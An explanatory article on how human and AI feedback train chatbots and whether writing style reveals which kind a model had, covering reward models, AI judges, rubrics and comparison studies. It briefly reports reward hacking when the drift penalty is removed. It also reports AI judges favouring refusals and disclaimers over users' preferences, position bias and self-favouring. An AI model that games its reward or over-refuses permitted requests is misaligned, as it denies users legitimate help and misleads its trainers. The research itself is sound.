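# Telling human feedback from AI feedback by a chatbot's writing style

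## How human and AI feedback enter a chatbot's training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Developers train the model in several steps, and in the later steps they use judgments of its own answers, such as which of two answers is better or what score out of ten an answer deserves. At first, only people could give judgments good enough to train on, but language models now give many too. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in nearly the same way as the newer one, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

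Chatbots also have recognisable habits of style. Their answers tend to use headings and bulleted lists, favour certain words, and include caveats. Some readers take these habits as a sign that an AI judged the chatbot's answers during training. Whether that inference can work depends on how a verdict gets into a model and on what makes a verdict "human" or "AI", which is less obvious than it sounds.

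### From raw text to preferences

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant.

Next, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers don't stop there because good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to copy, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. People once wrote most of the examples for supervised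 fine-tuning, but Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title, that text from stronger models has largely replaced theirs. A chatbot can therefore pick up another model's writing style before anyone has judged the chatbot's own answers.

The developer then samples two or more answers to the same prompt, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, and has a judge compare them. Human raters often mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which didn't allow ties. The reward model trains only on which answer won, so most of that detail is discarded. As Lambert points out, the winning answer doesn't have to be good, only better than the alternative.

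A few tens of thousands of verdicts can't cover everything a chatbot will ever write, so the developer fits a reward model to them. This is usually a pretrained language model whose final, word-predicting layer the developer has replaced with a new layer that outputs one number, the reward r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the verdicts:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

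Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, while an answer with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The last stage is preference training. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. Without that penalty, the model tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of compared answers.

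Manning's *Alignment through principles*, a textbook chapter, reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The last step changes the look of the prose a good deal. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from Tülu 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. The version with only supervised fine-tuning answers in four paragraphs of plain prose. After a length-controlled variety of DPO, the answer contains roughly the same information but has a five-item numbered list with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, and another numbered list of challenges.

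### One prompt, two judges

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's verdicts on answers from many models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The preferred answer came from GPT-4. It named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of the model's last update, with a note that political positions change and a suggestion to check recent sources.

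A paid rater judging this pair would see both answers side by side, along with a set of instructions, and would click a point on the scale. The training record then holds the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the reason for the choice. The winning answer is correct, but it is also longer and includes a caveat, so a reward model trained on many such pairs may credit any of these features. If correct answers usually include caveats, the model can learn to reward the caveats too, whether the judge is a person or an AI.

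An AI judge can also compare the same pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024), describes how. Their prompt explained the task, sometimes added a few worked examples, then showed the conversation with the two candidate answers and ended with words such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written choice, and rescaled them to sum to one. Because the order of the answers affects the result, especially with small judges, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the Ramaphosa answer got 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other (invented figures), the label would be 0.85 against 0.15, whereas the human rater's click would record only which answer won. In a variant, the judge first writes an explanation of which answer is better, and the researchers add that explanation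 to the prompt before asking for the choice.

Once the labels are collected, both methods train the chatbot in the same way. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the original human labels for the same datasets. They started both reward models from the same small model and ran the same kind of reinforcement learning with each. Any difference in style between the resulting chatbots must therefore come from the labels or from chance.

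Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. If that's right, individual raters' quirks partly cancel out across a large workforce, whereas an AI judge's quirk can appear in every label it gives.

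### Judges without a reward model, and judges with a checklist

Lee and colleagues also tested a direct form of AI feedback that doesn't require fitting a reward model to AI labels. A language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the chatbot is still training. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the chatbot, so it becomes less reliable as the chatbot's answers change. A general-purpose language model used as a judge doesn't depend on that fixed set of early answers, but it has to run on every sampled answer.

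In a third form, the judge gets a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five items are hard rules (such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and five are looser principles about clarity, engaging language or consistent formatting. The judge goes through the list, and the results add up to a reward. Language models often write the rubrics too, one per prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer.

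When a program can check an answer, such as by comparing a maths answer with the answer key, the feedback comes from neither a human nor an AI. Lambert describes a case that involves even less judgement, in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, then records the first as the winner without a person or a language model comparing them.

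### What "source of feedback" means

The question "human or AI?" bundles together three others. Who gave the verdict? Who wrote the criteria? Whose preferences trained the judge?

The most workable definition uses only the first question, who judged the model's answers. Feedback is human if a person, whether a paid rater or a user, compared or scored the answers, and AI if a language model did. The other two questions, who wrote the criteria and what the judge was trained on, still matter because they affect which preferences the feedback reflects, but they don't work as ways to label it. Most of the leading models now used as judges have been through preference training themselves, some of it on human verdicts. If human verdicts anywhere in the chain made feedback human, hardly any AI feedback would remain. Labelling by who wrote the criteria would make even the original example of AI feedback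 count as human. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced RLAIF with a method in which people wrote a list of principles and a model did the judging, with no human labels for harmful outputs.

When a model applies a human-written constitution, it gives AI feedback under human criteria. But the constitution is no longer clearly human-written, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version, lists "several Claude models" among the authors.

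A paid rater with a detailed guideline gives human feedback under criteria that somebody else wrote. These guidelines can be long. Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the data vendor settle before work starts. The same text can guide a human or an AI judge. Lee and colleagues deliberately made one of their AI judge's prompts resemble the instructions human raters get. If a guideline asks for well-organised answers, training with either judge may produce a chatbot that gives them, and their organisation would then be evidence of the guideline rather than of the kind of judge.

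Whether a reward model gives human or AI feedback depends on the source of the labels it was fitted to, because its new final layer can't usefully score quality until it has been fitted to them. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, the textbook case of RLHF, a machine produced every score, but the scores count as human feedback because the reward model had been fitted to human labels. A reward model fitted to AI labels passes on AI feedback.

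That argument is harder to apply to an AI judge that was itself trained on human preferences. *EnGRICH* (2026) concerns judges of this kind, which write a critique and then pick a winner. The training set had 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with critiques by people. The rest recorded only which answer won, and came from a mixture of public datasets that includes Anthropic's human-labelled conversations. One reason not to trace these judges' verdicts back to people is that the unmodified language model, which the experiment uses as a baseline, could already judge answers before training on any of those pairs. The human data adjusted tendencies the model already had, so "AI feedback from a judge trained partly on human preferences" seems the fair description. But the distinction is a matter of degree, since a conventional reward model also inherits a pretrained model's way of representing text,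 and someone could reasonably draw the line in a slightly different place.

Rubrics can also combine human and AI feedback. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored answers against criteria that human experts had curated, about seven per prompt. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes the rubric for each emotional-support conversation. The researchers train that model on human preference pairs, rewarding it when its rubric scores the preferred reply higher, so human choices still shape the rubrics.

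If a rater uses a chatbot to look up who governs South Africa and then decides for herself which answer is better, the judgment is hers. If she pastes in both answers and clicks whichever one the chatbot picks, the judgment comes from a language model. Under the definition, the first is human feedback and the second is AI feedback, but the developer may record both as human data because both clicks come from a human account.

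### What developers say about their own mix

Released chatbots are rarely trained on only human or only AI feedback. Anthropic's documents related to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describe several sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company hires workers through data platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus. It adds that chats may be used for training if users have pressed a thumbs button or otherwise agreed, and that some synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not available outside the company. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. None of these documents gives the share of feedback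 that came from each source.

According to Lambert, the reports on NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models also describe a mix of human preference data, from the vendor Scale AI, and feedback from language models. He says the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models in general is unknown. He also notes that companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason to disclose little about it.

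Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model in the original Constitutional AI work already learned from a mix of human and AI preferences. The realistic question about a commercial chatbot is therefore usually what share of its feedback came from humans, and the answer depends on whether the share is measured by number of labels or by spending. If a human label costs a dollar and an AI label costs a cent, a developer who spends equally on both will have about 1% human labels by count and 50% by budget. The split can also vary by topic or difficulty. Lambert cites research that found the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and the bulk to an AI judge. In a chatbot trained that way, the AI judge might mostly shape the style of everyday conversation, and human raters the style of answers to difficult questions, so a single figure for the whole model would describe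 neither very well.

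## The inference from style to source, premise by premise

Developers publish little about who judged a chatbot's answers, but anyone can collect the answers. Suppose a reader goes through a few hundred from a new chatbot, finds headings and bold labels even in replies to simple questions, and concludes that an AI judge scored the model during training. Her conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Human raters and AI judges reward different styles.
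2. Training carries that difference into the trained model.
3. The difference survives later training and the settings in which people use the chatbot.
4. Nothing else commonly produces the same marks.

### What fails if a premise is false

If people and AI judges reward headings equally, a model's use of headings can't show which of them supplied the feedback. Their preferences must differ, but a difference in degree is enough. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found such a difference between people and three AI judges. Both groups tended to reject answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy, but this framing reduced an answer's chance of winning by at least seven percentage points more with the AI judges.

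Human and AI judges can also have different tastes without affecting the model's style differently. A judge can only choose between answers that the model already produces, so if none of the sampled answers has headings, a preference for headings won't affect the labels. The penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point also limits how far the style can change. If training doesn't pass on the difference in taste, a model trained on AI feedback will read like one trained on human feedback.

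Later stages can also change a model's style. A developer may add more fine-tuning or a second round of feedback from another judge, or use a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to request short, plain answers. Any of these can remove headings that an earlier judge encouraged, or add headings that no judge rewarded. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model's recognisable style persists across different prompts, and that some features reveal the source model even after paraphrase or translation. But those findings concern a model's style as a whole, and the part that came from the judge could be more fragile than the rest.

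The premise about other causes can fail even when the rest of the account is true. An AI judge may have taught the chatbot to use headings. But if human-judged chatbots usually use headings too, because they imitated another model's text or because paid raters followed a guideline to reward organised answers, the reader still can't tell which kind of feedback the chatbot had. Model family is another possible cause, since *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that models of the same family share a recognisable style.

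### Marks, signatures and three different questions

A stylistic mark is one measurable feature of how a model writes, such as the number of headings per thousand words or how often it uses a favoured word. A stylistic signature is a set of marks that together separate one group of models from another. A group can be a single model, and signatures of single models do exist. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which many models answered the same prompts and a classifier was trained to recognise which model had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate, and for models that had been through the later training stages, it did better than chance when given only the first few tokens.

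The classifier learned from texts whose authors the researchers knew. To recognise the judge behind a model's feedback, a classifier would likewise need text from many models whose judges are known, and the models would have to be varied enough. If all the AI-judged examples came from one company and all the human-judged ones from another, the classifier could score perfectly by learning to tell the companies apart.

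Researchers who identify human authors have had the same problem. In *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) warn that some methods can attribute an anonymous text to a suspect merely because the text and the suspect's known writing are both about grief therapy.

"Who judged this chatbot?" can mean at least three things, and they get harder in this order.

To tell from style whether any AI judge was used, an outsider needs to find features that AI judges in general encourage more than people do. But developers usually mix human and AI feedback, so a commercial chatbot in 2026 probably had an AI judge whatever its style, and examining its writing adds little evidence.

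**Which judge was it?** Identifying a particular AI judge requires that AI judges differ from one another as well as from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with human raters and found that the judges departed from people in largely the same ways. This makes it easier to tell that an AI judge was used, but harder to tell which one. Judges do differ in some preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that each judge in its experiments favoured its own "student", a model trained on text from that judge or a closely related model. But a chatbot that writes like a particular judge may have picked up the style as a student, while the feedback came from elsewhere.

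The inference also has a theoretical limit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions (rules that assign a score to each outcome) can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to behaviour. If two reward functions lead an agent to behave identically, nobody can tell from the behaviour which one it had. Choosing between a few known judges is easier than reconstructing a reward function from scratch, but an outsider still can't distinguish two judges that would train the same habits into a chatbot.

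**What share of the feedback did it give?** To infer the share of AI feedback from a mark, the outsider has to know how the mark grows with that share, which depends on the judge. Suppose one judge would raise the share of answers with headings by 30 points if it gave all the feedback, and proportionally less if it gave less. With a third of the feedback, it would add 10 points. A second judge with a weaker preference for headings might add 10 points while giving all the feedback. The two chatbots would look the same on this mark, although one had three times as much AI feedback as the other.

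Forensic scientists also treat such questions separately. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, includes the example of a glass fragment that an expert can identify as typical bottle glass without being able to tell which bottle it came from.

### How far one mark should move a belief

The same guidance explains how to weigh evidence of this kind. An expert asks how much more probable the observation would be if one proposition were true rather than the other. Applied to a stylistic mark, the comparison is:

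likelihood ratio = P(mark, given AI feedback) / P(mark, given human feedback)

A ratio of 1 means the mark is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours human feedback. To get from the ratio to a belief, Nini and colleagues set out Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model had either only AI feedback or only human feedback, and that a certain mark appears in 60% of the AI-judged models and 40% of the human-judged ones. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds that a model was AI-judged moves to odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, after seeing the mark. Counting models gives the same result. Out of 50 AI-judged and 50 human-judged models, 30 and 20 have the mark, so 30 of the 50 models with the mark were AI-judged. If the mark is missing, the ratio is 40/60 and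 the probability falls to 40%.

The figure 60% turns up twice by coincidence, because the example starts with equal numbers of AI-judged and human-judged models. Suppose instead that only 20 models in 100 had an AI judge. Then 12 AI-judged models and 32 human-judged ones show the mark, so a model with the mark has a 27% chance of having had an AI judge, even though 60% of AI-judged models still show it. Treating the two percentages as interchangeable is an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, or the transposed conditional.

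A high starting belief has the opposite effect. Someone who was already 80% sure of an AI judge has odds of 4 to 1, which the mark raises to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Only six of those 86 percentage points come from the chatbot's style, though the figure could be mistaken for a confident reading of it. In court, as Nini and colleagues explain, the forensic expert gives only the likelihood ratio and leaves the final odds to whoever decides the case. Anyone who gives a probability that a chatbot had an AI judge should also give the probability they started with.

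Several weak marks can add up to a strong case if they are independent, meaning that among AI-judged models, and also among human-judged ones, having one mark doesn't make another more likely. Three independent marks with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 3.4, which raises an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to about 77%. Getting past 95% would take eight such marks. If the three marks always occur together, the second and third add nothing, and the reader's confidence should stay at the 60% that one mark supports.

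Real stylistic marks are probably partly correlated. A model that uses more headings may well use more bullet points and bold text too, and counting all three as independent clues would then overstate the evidence. Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features of answers, and grouping the correlated ones cut that number by about 30% in one dataset and 20% in the other.

The invented 60% and 40% can also show how the four premises affect the ratio. Assume that other causes put the mark into 40% of all models, whoever judged them, and that human raters never add it. If an AI judge adds the mark to a third of the models that would otherwise lack it, a figure that combines the first three premises, the share of AI-judged models with the mark rises by 20 percentage points to 60%. If other causes instead put the mark into only 5% of models and the AI judge's effect stays the same, about 37%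 of AI-judged models show it, against 5% of human-judged ones. The ratio rises from 1.5 to roughly 7, and a reader who started undecided would be 88% confident of AI feedback after seeing that single mark. The rarer mark is much better evidence, even though most AI-judged models lack it. A search for useful marks should therefore probably start with habits that are rare among chatbots, which makes headings a poor candidate.

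### The missing human rate

Researchers have published long lists of AI judges' biases. The biases covered in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) include favouring longer answers, favouring answers that cite authorities, and following a stated majority (the bandwagon effect). One of its tests compares a judge's scores for an original answer, a refined version, and the refined version shown with the conversation that led to it. Work like this can show people who rely on a judge's scores that the judge is unreliable.

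A bias in AI judges helps identify the source of feedback only if human raters have it to a different degree. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time (an invented figure). If human raters pick it 50% of the time, long-windedness in a chatbot might suggest an AI judge. If they also pick it 65% of the time, long-windedness isn't evidence either way, and if they pick it 75% of the time, it suggests human raters. Lists of AI judges' biases usually leave out the human rate needed for this comparison. Maia Polo and colleagues note that few studies have uncovered biases in human ratings at all.

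Some researchers do measure both human and AI preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, preferred answers from OpenAI's models at a rate 12 percentage points above the human rate. That figure is usable because it is measured against a human baseline. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges viewed refusals made for ethical reasons more favourably than human users did.

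Maia Polo and colleagues build the human rate into their statistics. In simplified form, their model is:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The human score already includes whatever people like about the feature, so γ measures only how much more or less the AI judge favours it than people do. If people and the judge like long answers equally, γ is zero. For length, γ was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so the judges favoured brevity more than people did. For bold text, it was positive for all six on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

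The result for length goes against the usual view that AI judges over-reward long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think the difference arises because they analysed individual answers, whereas the earlier work they cite averaged over whole systems. Their figures are associations in existing data, not experimental results, so the question remains open. If they're right, a chatbot's wordiness would suggest human feedback rather than AI feedback.

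The likelihood ratio compares trained models, and training may strengthen or weaken the raters' preferences, so even a good measurement of human raters is only a proxy for the denominator. The denominator is the rate of the mark among models trained on human feedback, and those models have to be comparable to the one in question. Nini and colleagues cite earlier tests of an authorship method that checks a disputed text against texts by other people. On chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time when the other people's texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles.

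Comparing a chatbot from 2026 with one trained on human feedback in 2022 can lead to the same mistake, because other parts of chatbot training have also changed since then. A fair comparison would use models trained on human feedback that are close to the newer chatbot in age, size and family, and few commercial chatbots now qualify.

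## Whether human raters and AI judges prefer different styles

Few chatbots are suitable for a fair comparison of trained models, but researchers can test the first premise without training any models. They give people and AI judges the same pairs of answers and compare their choices.

Wedgwood and colleagues used three datasets in which people had already chosen between two chatbot answers: PRISM, Community Alignment, and votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They kept only the first exchange of each English conversation. They also dropped questions with an objectively correct answer, since choices there would mostly depend on which answer was right. GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged the remaining 27,734 pairs.

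### Finding the features behind a verdict

Most earlier studies tested for a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers. Wedgwood and colleagues wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted one answer's list from the other's in each pair to record how the two differed. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each of these differences from only 32 features, using about four per pair. Because the network can use so few features at a time, each one tends to capture a single recognisable contrast, such as answering a request versus refusing it.

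GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs of answers in which that feature was strongest. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then read 100 other pairs and picked the answer in each that fitted the description better. The researchers accepted the description if these picks matched the feature more often than chance would explain, which they did for 18 of the 32 features.

For each feature, they estimated how much it changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant:

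P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β × D + γ × length difference)))

D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does. The effect of the feature is the average change in A's chance of winning when D goes from 0 to 1. If A wins 55% of the time when it has more of the feature and 45% when B has more, the effect is ten percentage points. Calculating the effect separately for the human choices and for each judge's choices gives a human rate to compare the judges with, which lists of AI biases usually lack.

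However, all 32 features together predict a judge's choices with a score of only 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features learned directly from the judge's own choices reach 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those had a description that passed the check. AI judges evidently respond to qualities that no one has yet described, and these could include further differences from people.

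### Where people and the three judges disagree

The AI judges agreed with the human choice in 68% to 70.5% of pairs, and with one another in about 82%. This suggests that the judges share preferences that differ from people's, although the same pattern could arise if people chose less consistently.

Human raters and AI judges disagree most clearly over concreteness. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that stress flexibility or embrace uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Suppose someone asks how to settle into a new city, and one answer gives a weekly schedule with a target number of social events while another suggests staying open to whatever turns up. The judges would be more likely than people to choose the schedule.

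The AI judges differ on refusals and disclaimers. When one answer met a potentially sensitive request and the other refused, meeting the request helped an answer about four points less with Claude than with people, while the other two judges were close to people. For plainly inappropriate or harmful requests, the gap was about six points for both Claude and GPT-5.1. Claude was also the only judge to mark down answers that expressed a personal stance or identity without mentioning AI limitations. These results fit Pasch's earlier finding that AI judges favour refusals more than users do, but the preference for disclaimers seems specific to Claude.

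Claude also favoured the second answer shown, choosing it in 61.2% of pairs, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. The order was random, so verdicts based only on the answers' content would have split evenly, and at least 22 or so of every 100 Claude verdicts must have depended on position. Training on such verdicts adds noise, but it can't teach a model to write in any particular style, because an answer's position was unrelated to its style.

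### Votes on Reddit

Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for academic questions and one for legal advice, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. GPT-5.1 usually picked the comment that Reddit users had rated lower, agreeing with them only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

On the academic forum, users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, more formal ones. On the legal forum, users rated automated replies that point to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. GPT-5.1 was also more cautious. It was about 16 points more favourable than users to comments that clarify facts or formal processes rather than suggest lawsuits or surveillance equipment. The gap was about the same size for detailed advice that goes beyond telling the person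 to call the police.

Reddit votes probably don't measure the same thing as rater verdicts. If they did, this gap would be by far the largest known between human and AI taste. A rater sees two answers side by side and has to choose one, often under written instructions. A Reddit user scrolls through a thread, sees how others have voted, and may vote for a comment because it is funny or she agrees with it. Reddit commenters are also mostly people, so votes on their comments aren't feedback on a model's answers.

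*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) gives some evidence that human raters' choices can differ from what a platform's own content would suggest. One hundred annotators compared AI answers with matched answers from platform users. They judged the plain AI answer less human-looking in 93.3% of comparisons, but said they would rather like or endorse it in 60.4%. The annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so their response to one may have influenced their response to the other.

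The 30% figure also needs checking. If the labels in the Reddit data were accidentally reversed, agreement that was really 70%, as on the general data, would appear as 30%. A reversal would also explain why users appear to love automated replies. Wedgwood and colleagues don't mention any such problem, and the two groups may really have opposite tastes. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result until someone replicates it.

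### Stories and citations

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an even starker contrast in fiction. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which has had extra training in working through a problem before it answers, and the other from a model without that training. The AI judge combined five set-ups of Llama and Qwen models, which scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. It favoured the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people gave those stories 55.2% of their votes.

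The first percentage is 59 out of 60 pairs, while the second is a share of 420 individual votes. A judge that scores one kind of story even slightly higher every time will favor it in 100% of pairs. Here, though, the average difference was 0.41 points on the five-point scale, which isn't trivial.

In the individual match-ups, GPT-5 got 60.0% and 62.9% of the human votes against GPT-4o at two levels of reasoning effort, and the judge favoured it in every pair. DeepSeek-R1 got only 42.9% of the human votes against DeepSeek-V3, but the judge favoured it in 95% of pairs. With the margin of error, the 42.9% could be anywhere from about 27% to 58%, so readers may have had no overall preference between the two DeepSeek models, but they clearly didn't share the judge's strong preference for R1. In one pair, all seven readers chose V3's story, but the judge scored R1's higher.

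The feature of style that the judge favored is harder to identify. It tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words fewer than GPT-4o's. But human votes also tended to favor shorter sentences, so short sentences would be poor evidence of an AI judge. Sentence length also can't explain the judge's preference for R1, because the two DeepSeek models write sentences of nearly the same length.

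The researchers had chosen these five set-ups because their scores matched human ratings of an earlier set of stories fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. That set included many stories by weaker models, which made differences in quality easier to see. A judge can evidently agree with people when the differences in quality are large but disagree with them when two answers are close. Preference training often involves close pairs, since both answers usually come from the same model.

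Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied citations, which are easier to count. They used two datasets of answers to scientific questions: SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by researchers, and ResearchQA, with 169 usable comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. Four open-weight models judged every pair in both orders. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

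| Feature of the answer | People, SciArena | AI judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | AI judges, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two judges; no clear effect for the others |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama; no clear effect for the others | −6.5 | No comparable drop |
| Greater length | No clear effect | Positive for three judges, negligible for Skywork | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three judges; no clear effect for Skywork |

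In both datasets, people preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but cited them fewer times. The differences between people and AI judges are less consistent. In SciArena, all four judges gave more weight to varied citations than people did, whereas in ResearchQA people seem to have given them more weight. Whether a wide range of sources looks like a sign of AI or human feedback might therefore depend on the dataset.

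People in ResearchQA also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points, but the judges showed no comparable reaction. This may be because people could open the cited sources and the judges couldn't. The judges did react to other errors in the references. When Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in the cited titles or changed the publication years, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, even though future years are plainly impossible.

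The evidence on length is similarly mixed. GPT-5.1 preferred longer academic advice than Reddit users did, and in SciArena, three of Hou and colleagues' judges preferred longer answers when people showed no clear preference. In ResearchQA, people favoured length more than any of the judges did, and Maia Polo and colleagues found that six judges favoured brevity more than people did. These studies differ in their questions, answers, raters and ways of measuring the effect. Until someone can predict whether people or AI judges will favour length more, a chatbot's wordiness is very weak evidence of which of them judged it.

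### "Delve" and the tastes of human raters

Studies so far have measured people mainly as a baseline for AI judges. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) instead investigated whether human raters had led language models to use words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", which readers often take as signs of AI writing.

The study first compared two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model from Meta, one before and one after fine-tuning and preference training. Each version continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6 in the earlier one, and "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more often, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.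 Preference training is a plausible cause, but the two versions also differ in other ways, such as instruction tuning and safety training.

Juzek and Ward had the later Llama version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and scored each abstract on its use of the words that had increased. They removed abstracts containing any of 21 notorious words, such as "delve", because people might recognise them. From the rest they built 30 pairs of similar length and content, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring abstract. They recruited 400 participants online, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

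That result comes from a little over half of the participants. Juzek and Ward excluded the other 187 (46.8%), most for failing attention checks and some for answering too fast or finishing too few items. Exclusions on this scale are normal in online studies, but they may matter here because they removed many of the hurried raters, who Juzek and Ward suggest may use certain words as a shortcut for quality.

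The statistical evidence for this preference is also weaker than it looks, though the preference may be real. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20 of them. A second model allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and it gives the same estimate of 0.524. But the significance test reported for that model compares the estimate with zero instead of 0.5, the value expected by chance. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 0.5, which isn't significant by the usual standard.

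"Nuanced" fits the theory poorly. It had the largest increase of any word, more than eightyfold, yet participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suspect that "nuanced" now stands out as an AI word. If so, raters who worked before it became known as one may have liked it more.

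Juzek and Ward had seen something similar in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Raters in India showed no significant preference between abstracts with and without overused words, but they disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward also looked into the popular explanation that "delve" comes from the raters' Nigerian English. In a collection of texts from several varieties of English, they found no sign that the overused words were especially common in any one variety.

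Neither study gave the same pairs to an AI judge, so we don't know how often one would prefer the overused words. Without that rate, we can't use the words to tell whether a chatbot's feedback came from humans or AI. The pairs from the later study are public, so the rate would be easy to measure.

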